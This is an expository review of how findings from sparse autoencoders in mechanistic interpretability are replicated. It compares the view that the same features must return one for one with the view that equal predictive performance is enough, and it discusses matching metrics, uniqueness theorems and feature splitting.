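# Canonical labels or predictive equivalence as the standard for replicating interpretability findings

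## What it takes for an interpretability finding to replicate

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. Researchers usually break the network's internal activity into parts, name the parts ("legal citations", "adverbs of frequency") and describe how they combine. Such a finding replicates when a second investigation confirms it, but it is hard to say what counts as confirmation, because a second run of the same method on the same network often yields different parts that account for the network's activity about as well as the first set.

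### From neurons to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer. This list is the token's activation at that layer. In Pythia-70m, a small open model used in many of these experiments, each activation has 512 numbers.

Reading an activation one entry, or neuron, at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, meaning its own mixture of neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu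 and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cautions that superposition remains a hypothesis and that neurons with several meanings can arise without it. In a toy case from Bricken and colleagues, a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each calling for a different next token. The model's average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires in only one context and about 0.7 if it fires in two. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though it could have responded to just one context.

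Hence the move from neurons to directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on a large collection of activations from the first. Its task is to rebuild each activation x as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set:

f = σ(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The first line is the encoder, which multiplies the activation by a learned table of weights W, with learned offsets b and c, and applies a rule σ that sets most of the results to zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the directions d₁ to dₙ in the amounts the encoder computed. The set of directions is the SAE's dictionary, and one direction together with the rule for when it is active is a feature. There are normally many more features than entries in the activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*,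 trained a dictionary of 16 million directions on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

The older standard design uses the ReLU rule, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + … + |fₙ|)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the total amount of feature activity multiplied by λ. Penalising the number of active features directly would be closer to what researchers want, but that number hardly ever changes when the weights change slightly, so gradient-based training can't reduce it. The SAE could lower the L1 penalty by making every f tiny and every direction long, so designers fix the length of each direction at one. The penalty also makes the values of active features too low. If a single feature should have strength a, minimising (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2.

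TopK avoids the shrinkage by fixing sparsity directly. It keeps the k largest encoder outputs, sets the rest to zero and minimises only the squared error. Researchers usually judge the result by its explained variance, whichever design they use. Gao and colleagues divide the squared error by the error from always guessing the average activation, and subtracting that ratio from one gives the explained variance.

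Neither loss specifies a particular set of directions. Two dictionaries with the same error and the same sparsity are equally good solutions to the training objective, and they must coincide only under the conditions given by certain uniqueness theorems. Bricken and colleagues asked early on whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact, and left the question open.

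### Comparing two dictionaries

To check whether a second SAE has found the same features, we first need to know which features to compare. Their numbering doesn't help, because feature 17 in one run has no special connection with feature 17 in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) explains this with a shuffled SAE. Reordering the features the same way in the encoder and decoder produces an SAE that computes exactly the same function, even though its weights look quite different.

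Researchers therefore match features by direction, mostly with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in one dictionary with the most similar feature in the other, so two features may share a counterpart. One-to-one matching rules this out by using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. If two features have the same closest counterpart, at least one of them must be paired with a less similar feature. One-to-one matching is stricter in principle, but the choice seems to matter little in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares the two rules and reports that 97.8% of the features matched under either rule were matched under both. Paulo and Belrose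 also found only a small difference.

Matching always produces pairs, however poor, so a cut-off is needed to separate real counterparts from leftovers. The usual cut-off is a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. Paulo and Belrose match features once by decoder directions and once by encoder weights, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. They justify using a cut-off by noting that the pairs fell into two clusters, one of close matches and one of pairs with little similarity. In an example pair with a cosine of 0.75, automatically generated labels described both features as percent symbols. In another, at 0.44, one label was about legal citations and the other about punctuation. These hand-picked pairs illustrate what the cut-off is meant to do, but they don't show how reliably it does it.

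Other papers keep the 0.7 threshold but change the matching rule. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, match features by nearest neighbour on decoder directions only, and call a feature stable if it clears 0.7 in every other run. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) has both a loose and a strict nearest-neighbour count. Because "shared at 0.7" can mean rather different things, a percentage is hard to interpret without its matching rule.

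There is decent evidence that, in a high-dimensional dictionary, the 0.7 cut-off separates real matches from chance ones. Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other, and no rotated pairing exceeded 0.7. In unrotated pairs, the activity of stable features had a median correlation of 0.90 with that of their best match, against 0.03 or less for the second-best match. Features can also be matched by their activity from the start. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares the usual decoder matching with matching based on how strongly features respond to 50,000 images. Both methods rank SAE designs in the same order, although individual scores shift (for a ReLU SAE, the mean decoder cosine goes from 0.525 to 0.496).

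### Reproducing, replicating, and what can vary

*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (US National Academies, 2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results from studies that ask the same question with their own data. Older computing papers may use the two words the other way round, as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) did until *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped them. Under the current ACM definitions, an independent group reproduces a computational result with the original authors' materials and replicates it with materials built from scratch.

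Even reproduction can fail. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated evaluator that re-ran interpretability studies conducted by AI research agents. The code often did not run because packages were missing or array shapes did not match. For one study of how a model predicts acronyms, the re-run found an overlapping set of model components, but a score that was 0.66 in the original was 0.72 in the re-run. This gap appeared in all three evaluations.

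Retraining an SAE from a new seed, the number that fixes its random starting weights, doesn't fit either of the two words well. The data and code are the same, but one setting has changed, and nobody expects identical output. *PRIMAD-LID* (Aloqalaa, Soiland-Reyes and Goble, 2026) builds on a more useful scheme for such cases, which records whether each component of a study (platform, research objective, code, method, people, data and parameter values) stayed fixed or varied. Under this scheme, a new seed is a changed parameter, and retraining with it tests robustness. The scheme also shows that a report of a rerun is incomplete without a description of what changed.

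In interpretability the candidates are these:

- **The SAE's seed.** Paulo and Belrose, and Lim and colleagues, keep the training data and its order fixed, so that only the starting weights differ. Lim and colleagues point out that a shared data order probably makes the runs easier to match. Even so, two SAEs on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features in Paulo and Belrose's test. In their preprint, Paulo and Belrose (2025) put this down to the loss having many local optima, solutions that no small adjustment improves.
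- **The SAE's design and size.** ReLU and TopK SAEs can cut up the same activations differently, and a larger dictionary tends to split features. Barez and colleagues give the example of a single "bank" feature that becomes "investment bank" and "river bank".
- **The network's seed.** Here the network itself is new, and its activations need not use the same coordinates. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70m. Moving an SAE unchanged from one copy to another failed badly, and the post's proposal is that the features agree only after an unknown rotation.
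- **The analyst's choices.** Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, held the network, the task and the software fixed and varied settings such as the evaluation metric and the method of ablation (removing a part to see what changes). Every setting came from a published implementation. The summary of where and how widely the network did its work differed in 73.2% of pairs of settings.

The SAE's seed is the easiest of these to overlook. Another group had reported aligning SAEs from adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection. Paulo and Belrose then learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they think the result probably depends on this.

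Researchers who have stated what varied must still decide how much agreement to require. The National Academies warn that the choice of standard can change the verdict, and that the result may be a degree of replication rather than a pass or fail. Destefanis, Shepperd and Yousefi (2026), in *The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering*, reviewed ten replication studies in that neighbouring field and found that only six clearly stated the basis for their verdict. Their first recommendation is to set the criteria before looking at the results. Ten papers is a small sample, but the recommendation hardly rests on it, because the criterion alone determines the verdict in the following example.

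### Two dictionaries for one circle

Suppose a network's activations are two-dimensional and spread evenly around a circle of radius one. An SAE with no bias terms and one active feature per point reconstructs each point by projecting it onto the nearest direction in its dictionary. Dictionary A has directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Dictionary B, trained from another seed, has directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees.

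Take a point at an angle θ from its nearest direction. The projection has length cos θ and the squared error is sin²θ. The average activation is zero and every point has squared length one, so the explained variance is the average of cos²θ. With n evenly spaced directions, θ runs evenly from −180/n to 180/n degrees, and the average comes to

½ + (n/4π) sin(360°/n)

For n = 3, both dictionaries explain about 70.7% of the variance and span the same plane, so no measure of average reconstruction error can distinguish them.

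Their features, however, do not match well. Each direction in A is 60 degrees from its two nearest directions in B, so after the best one-to-one matching every cosine is 0.5, well below 0.7. One such matching pairs 0 with 60, 120 with 180 and 240 with 300. The feature at 0 is active from −60 to 60 degrees and its partner from 0 to 120, so they coincide on half of their range. No other relabelling does better, so the active features match on only half the points. The two dictionaries also have different errors on individual points, even though their scores are equal. A rebuilds the point at 10 degrees with a squared error of 0.03 and B with an error of 0.59, but B makes up the difference at other points.

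The verdict also depends on whether the score takes sign into account. B's directions are exactly A's with the sign reversed. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, score dictionaries by the absolute value of the cosine, which ignores sign, so A and B match perfectly. But for features that can only be zero or positive, the sign should count, because the feature at 0 degrees and the one at 180 are never active on the same point.

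If each dictionary instead has four directions, with B offset from A by 45 degrees, both explain about 81.8% of the variance. Every matched cosine is 0.707, just over the cut-off, so all four features count as replicated under the customary rule. But even the best relabelling agrees on only half the points, and the activity of matched features correlates at about 0.32, far below the 0.90 that Lim and colleagues measured. The features pass because, on a circle, any rotation of four evenly spaced directions leaves each one within 45 degrees of a counterpart. The null baseline, the score a comparison gives when there is nothing real to find, is therefore a perfect score here. It was zero in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m, so a cosine of 0.7 means little until the baseline for the same space is known.

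Adding directions does not settle which dictionary is right, either. Eight directions explain 95% of the variance, and the share approaches 100% as more are added, regardless of where the first one lies. Gao and colleagues make the same point about real SAEs, that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature could reconstruct every activation perfectly without revealing any structure.

Researchers give three answers to whether B replicates A in the three-direction case. If B must recover the same features one for one, it fails, because none of A's directions reappears in it. If it is enough for the dictionaries to predict the activations equally well, B replicates A, because both explain 70.7% of the variance. If the results must agree up to a transformation stated in advance, B replicates A if the researcher allowed rotations, but not if the researcher allowed only reordering and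 positive rescaling.

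## The view that the same features must return one for one

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of their 2025 position paper. They argue that researchers should report how well an SAE's features return when it is retrained with a new seed, as routinely as they report reconstruction error and sparsity, and that some SAEs already do well on this measure.

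### What depends on features returning

Song and colleagues explain the reasons for this view at greatest length in a 2025 preprint. If every run produces a different dictionary, other researchers can't check a feature, or a circuit built from it, and results don't accumulate. People and language models also put a lot of work into labelling features, which has to be repeated when a new run produces different ones. Song and colleagues also consider SAEs trained on private data, where outsiders may receive the dictionary and its labels but not the text behind them. A feature's return in several runs is then some of the only evidence outsiders have that it reflects the data rather than the starting weights.

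Two common uses of SAEs also seem to assume stable features: steering, which strengthens or weakens a feature to change the network's output, and unlearning, which suppresses features to remove a piece of knowledge. Song and colleagues argue that severe instability could mean that the results are artefacts of one seed. This argument is convincing for only some claims. A company that steers its model with one fixed dictionary needs the chosen feature to work, whether or not a second SAE would have found it. But if the company says that the network itself has a "deception" feature, it is making a claim about more than that dictionary, and a second run that finds no such feature is evidence against the claim.

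In the published version, Song and colleagues accept that for one-off applied work, longer training or a wider search over settings may be a better use of the budget than a second seed, provided the paper lists the missing check as a limitation.

### Strong feature consistency

Write the two dictionaries as matrices A and A′ whose columns are the feature directions. Song and colleagues call them strongly consistent if

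A′ = APD

where P reorders the columns and D multiplies each column by a number other than zero. A rotation of the whole dictionary therefore fails, and so does splitting one feature into two. D may contain negative numbers, so the two three-direction dictionaries on the circle pass.

Real dictionaries never agree exactly, so a score has to measure how close they come. Song and colleagues use the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

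PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/n) · max_σ Σᵢ |aᵢ · a′_σ(i)| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖a′_σ(i)‖)

Here n is the number of features in each dictionary and σ pairs feature i in the first with feature σ(i) in the second, so the score is the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one matching. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data whose true features are known, uses the same formula to compare a learned dictionary with those features.

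A PW-MCC of 0.8 can occur when every pair has a cosine of 0.8, or when four-fifths of the pairs match perfectly and the rest not at all, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the features returned.

### Why a sparse dictionary could be unique

Song and colleagues argue that sparsity rules out most of the ways to write an activation as a sum of directions, and they rely on an older result about when it rules out all but one. Without sparsity, having more directions than dimensions allows infinitely many such sums, which could suggest that no dictionary is the right one.

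The result needs the spark condition. A dictionary A satisfies it at sparsity k if, for any two lists of feature strengths f and f′ with at most k non-zero entries each,

Af = Af′ implies f = f′

This condition means that no activation has two different sparse descriptions, each using at most k directions. It is equivalent to requiring every set of 2k directions to be linearly independent, because subtracting one description of an activation from a different one would give a combination of at most 2k directions that sums to zero.

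Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved the uniqueness theorem in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* Suppose that a dictionary A with d directions satisfies the spark condition and generates the data exactly, with at most k features active per point. Then for a suitable set of

N = k · C(d,k)²

points, where C(d,k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d, any other dictionary of the same size that rebuilds all the points exactly from k features at a time must equal APD.

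In the case k = 3, all the points that use the same three features lie in one three-dimensional slice of the space. There are C(d,3) possible trios, so if a slice contains 3·C(d,3) points, at least three of them must also share a trio in the rival dictionary. Three points in general position determine the slice, so the rival trio must span it too. Requiring that many points in each of the C(d,3) slices gives the squared term in the formula. The slices then determine the individual directions. For example, the slice for features 1, 2 and 3 meets the slice for features 1, 4 and 5 only along feature 1.

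To apply this to SAEs, Song and colleagues need to meet three requirements. The strengths must be exactly sparse, which TopK ensures; reconstruction error must be almost zero on data that includes the required points; and the encoder must recover f when given Af. The last requirement implies the spark condition, because the encoder returns only one output for each input, so two different sparse descriptions can't produce the same activation.

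The circle example shows why the reconstruction error matters. Both three-direction dictionaries satisfy the spark condition at k = 1, since no two directions within either dictionary lie on the same line. But neither dictionary reconstructs the points exactly, so the theorem doesn't apply and the dictionaries can differ.

### The test on artificial data

Song and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data. They drew 16 random directions in 8 dimensions and built 50,000 points, each from 3 directions at random strengths. They then trained SAEs with exactly 16 features from five seeds. The TopK SAE, set to use 3 active features, matched the true directions with a score of 0.97. The standard SAE with an L1 penalty reached 0.72 during training and then fell to 0.63. In both cases, PW-MCC between runs rose and fell with this score, which they take as evidence that PW-MCC can stand in for the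 score when the true features are unknown.

The gap between the two designs is larger than it looks, because two unrelated sets of 16 random directions in 8 dimensions would score roughly 0.6. The standard SAE therefore did hardly better than chance, even though, by the theorem, its data had only one exact sparse solution. Uniqueness does not guarantee that training will find the solution, and Hillar and Sommer leave open whether it will.

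The small test's 50,000 points are enough, although the theorem's figure is about 19 times larger. For 16 features and k = 3, C(16,3) is 560, and the theorem gives 3 × 560² = 940,800 points. That number is sufficient rather than necessary, and it covers the worst case. Hillar and Sommer also show that k + 1 randomly drawn points per slice are enough with probability one. That is 4 points per slice here, and the test has about 89 for each of the 560 slices. A later theorem by Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, lowers the number needed for the guarantee with specially constructed data to 17,936, which is also fewer than the test used.

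For a language model with 16,384 features and 20 active at a time, the rule of k + 1 points per slice requires about 10⁶⁷ points, but Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Uniqueness may well hold with far less data than the theorems require, as Hillar and Sommer suspect from computer experiments, but no theorem in this line of work covers the actual training runs. In the published paper, Song and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a high score on real activations as evidence of approximate consistency, not as a formal guarantee. In the preprint, they made the stronger claim that TopK's training objective directly optimises for what the theorem requires.

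Real activations also break the theorem's other assumptions. Garfinkle and Hillar allow for small amounts of noise, with errors in the recovered directions that grow in proportion to it. They also allow the dictionary to be somewhat too large, but then fewer features are guaranteed to be recovered. If each of 16 true features appears in three of the required slices, one surplus direction reduces the guaranteed number to 14.

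A moderately good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran a harder artificial test with 3,200 true directions in 100 dimensions, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. Three SAE designs explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. TopK came close to perfect recovery in the setting the paper calls "constant".

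### The score on language models

Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of 0.82 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on activations from Pythia-160M, which have 768 dimensions. The score was 0.79 on Google's larger Gemma 2 2B. Random directions would score no more than about 0.15 in 768 dimensions, so this is strong evidence that much of a dictionary can return in a second run. But Song and colleagues searched for the settings that gave each design its highest PW-MCC, so these scores are closer to the best case than to what an ordinary pair of runs would give. Researchers also disagree about whether TopK is generally more stable than other designs.

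Similarity also varied widely around the average. In the Pythia dictionaries, features active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had a mean cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. Song and colleagues warn that if researchers discard features that fail to return, they may lose those for rare but important things, such as low-resource languages.

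A more serious gap is that PW-MCC does not measure when features are active. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two encoders can share a dictionary, reconstruct equally well and still activate different features. For example, if four directions lie in one plane, an encoder can represent any point in that plane using either the first two or the last two, and the reconstruction is the same.

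They name three obstacles to identifiability, by which they mean that separate runs reach nearly the same directions and the same feature strengths:

- **One-sided features.** Ordinary TopK allows only positive strengths, so a dictionary often needs two opposite directions to cover both ends of one line. They replace it with AbsTopK, which keeps the k strengths of largest size, whether positive or negative. (The encoder in Song and colleagues' own proof works this way too, so the proof doesn't strictly describe ordinary TopK.)
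- **Directions that overlap too much.** The authors add a training penalty that pushes features active together towards right angles. The goal is that (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for a small δ, where z is a list of feature strengths. They require this only for combinations of features that the data actually produce, since checking all of them would be hopeless.
- **An encoder that is too simple.** One multiplication followed by a cut-off may not find the best sparse description even when the dictionary is right. They let the encoder revise its answer over five steps.

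They prove that, under these conditions and with varied enough data, two SAEs with low reconstruction error must nearly agree on both directions and strengths. While formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean, they found that their assumption about the variety of the data was too weak and corrected it.

The table shows the results as Nelson and colleagues added the changes one after another. "Overlap" is the number of matched features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

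| SAE design | Artificial data: cosine | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia-160M: cosine | Pythia-160M: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The top row matters most for the one-for-one view. TopK's cosine on Pythia is 0.81, about what Song and colleagues found, but the overlap is only 0.40. With 40 features active per token, the two runs share roughly 23 of them. Directions can therefore match closely across runs even when the runs differ a lot in which features are present in a given text.

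The full set of changes nearly solved the artificial problem but did slightly worse than plain TopK on Pythia, even though it gave the lowest reconstruction error there. Nelson and colleagues attribute the worse result to the difficulty of optimisation. Allowing negative strengths was the only change that clearly helped on Pythia, but it didn't make the SAE more useful on their tests. Plain TopK was slightly better at detecting known concepts and clearly better at removing misleading correlations.

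### Directions and their labels

The argument about reusing labels holds only if a direction that returns still fits its earlier label. Song and colleagues tested this on matched pairs of features from two Pythia dictionaries. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labeled each feature from the ten passages that activated it most strongly, then rated the similarity of the two labels in each pair from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.11 had an average rating of 1.7, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. The model rated only 20 pairs per group, but the difference is large, and 83% of all pairs were in the group above 0.58.

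Close directions tend to receive similar labels, but those labels may be wrong, and a sensible label doesn't necessarily indicate a reproducible feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* cites earlier work in which automatic labelling gave plausible descriptions even in random settings.

Even a label that fits a feature's examples may not predict how the feature responds to other text. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* using Serbian, which has two alphabets that software can convert between without loss. He selected features in Google's Gemma 3 27B that responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a topic rather than a language or style. At layer 53, these features failed to respond to 7.3% of English rewordings and 30.1% of Serbian versions. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes"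 did not respond to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier when it was written in Serbian Cyrillic.

The selection favours English, so the fourfold difference is probably too large. The comparison between alphabets doesn't have this problem, and there the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin script. The gap was almost absent at layer 16. A manual check of a sample found that the labels mostly fit the examples they were based on, so the problem was how well they applied beyond those examples.

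Two features with the same label, such as "Olympic athletes", may match on their strongest English examples and differ elsewhere, so the shared label isn't evidence that one replicates the other. When a direction does return, its old label is worth reusing, but the label will still have any limits that nobody noticed the first time.

### Consistent and wrong

A method can also return the same wrong features every time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe how this could happen in *Sparse but Wrong*. They built artificial data with 50 true features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only 5 at a time. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. The SAE did better by mixing features that tend to occur together, so that one active feature could partly represent several. Features that rarely occur together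 mix with the opposite sign. The paper's hypothetical example is a "French poetry" feature that contains a little negative "Harry Potter".

Training with a second seed doesn't protect against this. They prove that when the limit on active features is too low, the true dictionary isn't even a local optimum, and in a smaller test, an SAE that started at the true dictionary moved away from it during training. They didn't measure whether different seeds arrive at the same mixtures, but they probably do to some degree, because the correlations in the data determine what gets mixed. They also think that most SAEs in use have too few active features. The most consistent TopK setting that Song and colleagues found on Pythia was k = 20, the lowest they tried. This doesn't show that 20 is too low, but the high PW-MCC doesn't rule that out.

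Song and colleagues recommend choosing k partly by looking for the highest PW-MCC. They support this with artificial data in which 8 of 40 features were active and recovery was best at k = 8. But the spark condition would need 16 independent directions, and the data had only 8 dimensions, so the result is an observation about training that the theorem doesn't explain. Song and colleagues do caution that a high PW-MCC with poor reconstruction may mean k is too small, and that consistency is no substitute for checking whether an explanation is faithful to the network.

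This objection doesn't refute Nelson and colleagues, who call consistency a prerequisite for recovering the truth but don't treat it as sufficient. Simple geometry shows why it is necessary. If two runs each recover a true feature with a cosine of 0.97, each recovered feature is about 14 degrees from the true one, so the two are at most about 28 degrees apart and their cosine is at least 0.88. If the two candidates for a feature have a cosine of only 0.5, they are 60 degrees apart, so at least one of them is 30 degrees or more from the truth.

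This holds for each true feature but not for PW-MCC as a whole. In another artificial test by Song and colleagues, SAEs with 160 features were trained on data that had only 80. They scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other, because the surplus features were different near-duplicates in different runs. A strict one-for-one test would have marked the second run as a failure to replicate, even though both dictionaries contained nearly all the true features. The argument from necessity also assumes that the network has a single true list of features, which is doubtful if its features can be divided further.

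## The view that equal prediction is enough

If a network has no single true list of features, it makes little sense to expect a second run to recover one. On the pragmatic view, a dictionary is one of what may be many equally useful ways of dividing up activation space. Paulo and Belrose interpret their own results this way. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, advise researchers to try SAEs of several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Their advice is about choosing a dictionary, but it implies that a second dictionary confirms the first if it does the same job equally well, whether or not the features match.

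Predictive equivalence suits applied work, where the dictionary only has to work, but the standard is incomplete until someone specifies the task the dictionary is meant for. Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that researchers have kept adding tests without first deciding what SAE features are for, although the purpose determines which properties matter.

### Four targets of prediction

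Researchers test dictionaries against four main targets. The most direct is the activations, scored by explained variance. Another is the next token. For this test, researchers run the network with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation and compare three losses.

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_SAE) / (L_removed − L_original)

L_original is the network's normal loss, L_SAE is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, and L_removed is the loss when zeros or the average activation replace them instead. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged. The score depends on the replacement used for L_removed. The smallest SAE that Leask and colleagues trained on OpenAI's GPT-2 Small scores 0.915 with zeros and 0.876 with the average.

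A third target is the answer to a task. In sparse probing, researchers train a simple classifier to answer a question, such as which language a text is in, using only one or a few features most closely related to the question. The last target is the effect of an edit. In the RAVEL test, researchers replace some of the feature strengths on the word "Paris" with those on "Tokyo". A good edit makes the network place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris, such as which language people speak there.

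Equal predictive accuracy on one target doesn't guarantee equal accuracy on another. Suppose an activation has two independent entries with equal variance, and later layers use only the first. Dictionary A reproduces only the first entry, and dictionary B only the second. Both explain 50% of the variance, but only A preserves the network's output.

Real SAEs can also improve on reconstruction and loss recovered without improving on other tests. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features. From the smallest to the largest, the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 and the loss recovered rose from 0.915 to 0.980. But the accuracy of one-feature probes rose on only some datasets. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) is an edit test that removes the features most closely tied to one class and checks whether only that class's classifier gets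 worse. TPP scores tended to fall as dictionary size increased.

The fall in TPP may be due more to the test than to large dictionaries. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests, and found that TPP scores got worse during training when the test removed 500 features. Taken at face value, that result would mean an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

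Chanin's comparison of four closely related SAE designs, each trained with three seeds, is better evidence. Different tests' rankings of these SAEs had an average correlation of only 0.08, so an SAE's rank on one test barely predicted its rank on another. Among very different designs, the correlation was 0.44. On several tests of task answers and edits, the best of the four designs was different for each seed.

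The effects of editing a model's activations seem especially hard to predict from reconstruction quality. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, studied AION-1, a network that estimates the brightness of galaxies from an image and a map of where the survey's software detected an object. Shifting the map by 25 pixels without changing the image cut the estimate by 79%. Kendiukhov then tried to repair the estimate by adding a feature's direction to the activations. Across 15 dictionaries, this restored between 26% and 75% of what was lost. Changing the SAE's seed alone moved the result by up to 18 percentage points, and reconstruction quality did not predict which dictionaries would work.

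### How features split and merge

Much of the case against a single privileged division into features comes from comparing dictionaries of different sizes. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If splitting were all that happened, a small dictionary would be a coarser version of a large one, and each would be complete at its own level of detail.

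Leask and colleagues tested this with SAE stitching, which inserts features from a larger SAE into a smaller one by adding their terms to the smaller SAE's sum. They call a feature novel if adding it lowers the reconstruction error, because it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the stitched SAE now represents the same thing twice, and they call the added feature a reconstruction feature.

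Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted features by cosine similarity. A feature counted as novel if its cosine similarity to its closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, they used 0.4 because the change in error pointed to a lower threshold. They first added the novel features, then linked all pairs above the threshold and replaced each group of linked features in the smaller SAE with its counterparts from the larger one. By repeating this, they converted the 768-feature SAE into one with 12,288 features.

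Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657 were novel compared with the 768-feature SAE. Adding them to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%, roughly half of the 18% gap between the two. One novel feature responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 where this feature was active and 2.70 elsewhere, compared with 2.52 and 2.23 for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE was therefore missing some information, as well as representing some coarsely.

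A larger dictionary fills such gaps but creates a different problem. Some reconstruction features resembled several features of the smaller SAE at once, as if the larger one had merged them. The pressure for sparsity explains why. Suppose a network has one direction for each of three languages and each of three subjects, all at right angles, and every text has one language and one subject. A dictionary with six features represents a German legal text as

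x = 1 · German + 1 · law

A dictionary with nine features can have a "German law" direction, (German + law)/√2, and represent the same text with that feature alone at strength √2. Both dictionaries reconstruct the text exactly, but the six-feature one uses two active features, with an L1 penalty of 2λ, while the nine-feature one uses one, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the merged feature even though language and subject vary independently. The merged feature has a cosine of 0.707 with each of the German and law directions, so stitching would link it to both.

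The same arithmetic produces feature absorption, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* lists as a known fault. It can happen when a specific concept always comes with a general one. Every mention of Paris is a mention of a capital city, so an SAE can use one fewer active feature by building the "capital city" direction into its "Paris" feature and leaving the general feature off. The reconstruction is just as accurate, but the "capital city" feature now has an exception not reflected in its label. A probe that used only this feature to detect capital cities would miss Paris, and a second dictionary could reconstruct equally well with different exceptions.

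To find out whether features in a large dictionary divide into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are another SAE's directions. They used the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE learned 2,304 directions of its own and used about four of them to rebuild each original. One original feature responded to Albert Einstein, and its decomposition has this form:

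d(Einstein) ≈ b + w₁ · scientists + w₂ · famous people + w₃ · German + w₄ · astronomy + …

The remaining parts included electricity and words that start with a capital E. Leask and colleagues then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the labels of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing them with those features made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate.

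This is good evidence that features in large dictionaries share parts, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the features' directions. The result also doesn't show that "German" and "scientists" are the network's real units, since a smaller meta-SAE might divide the features differently. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical features exist.

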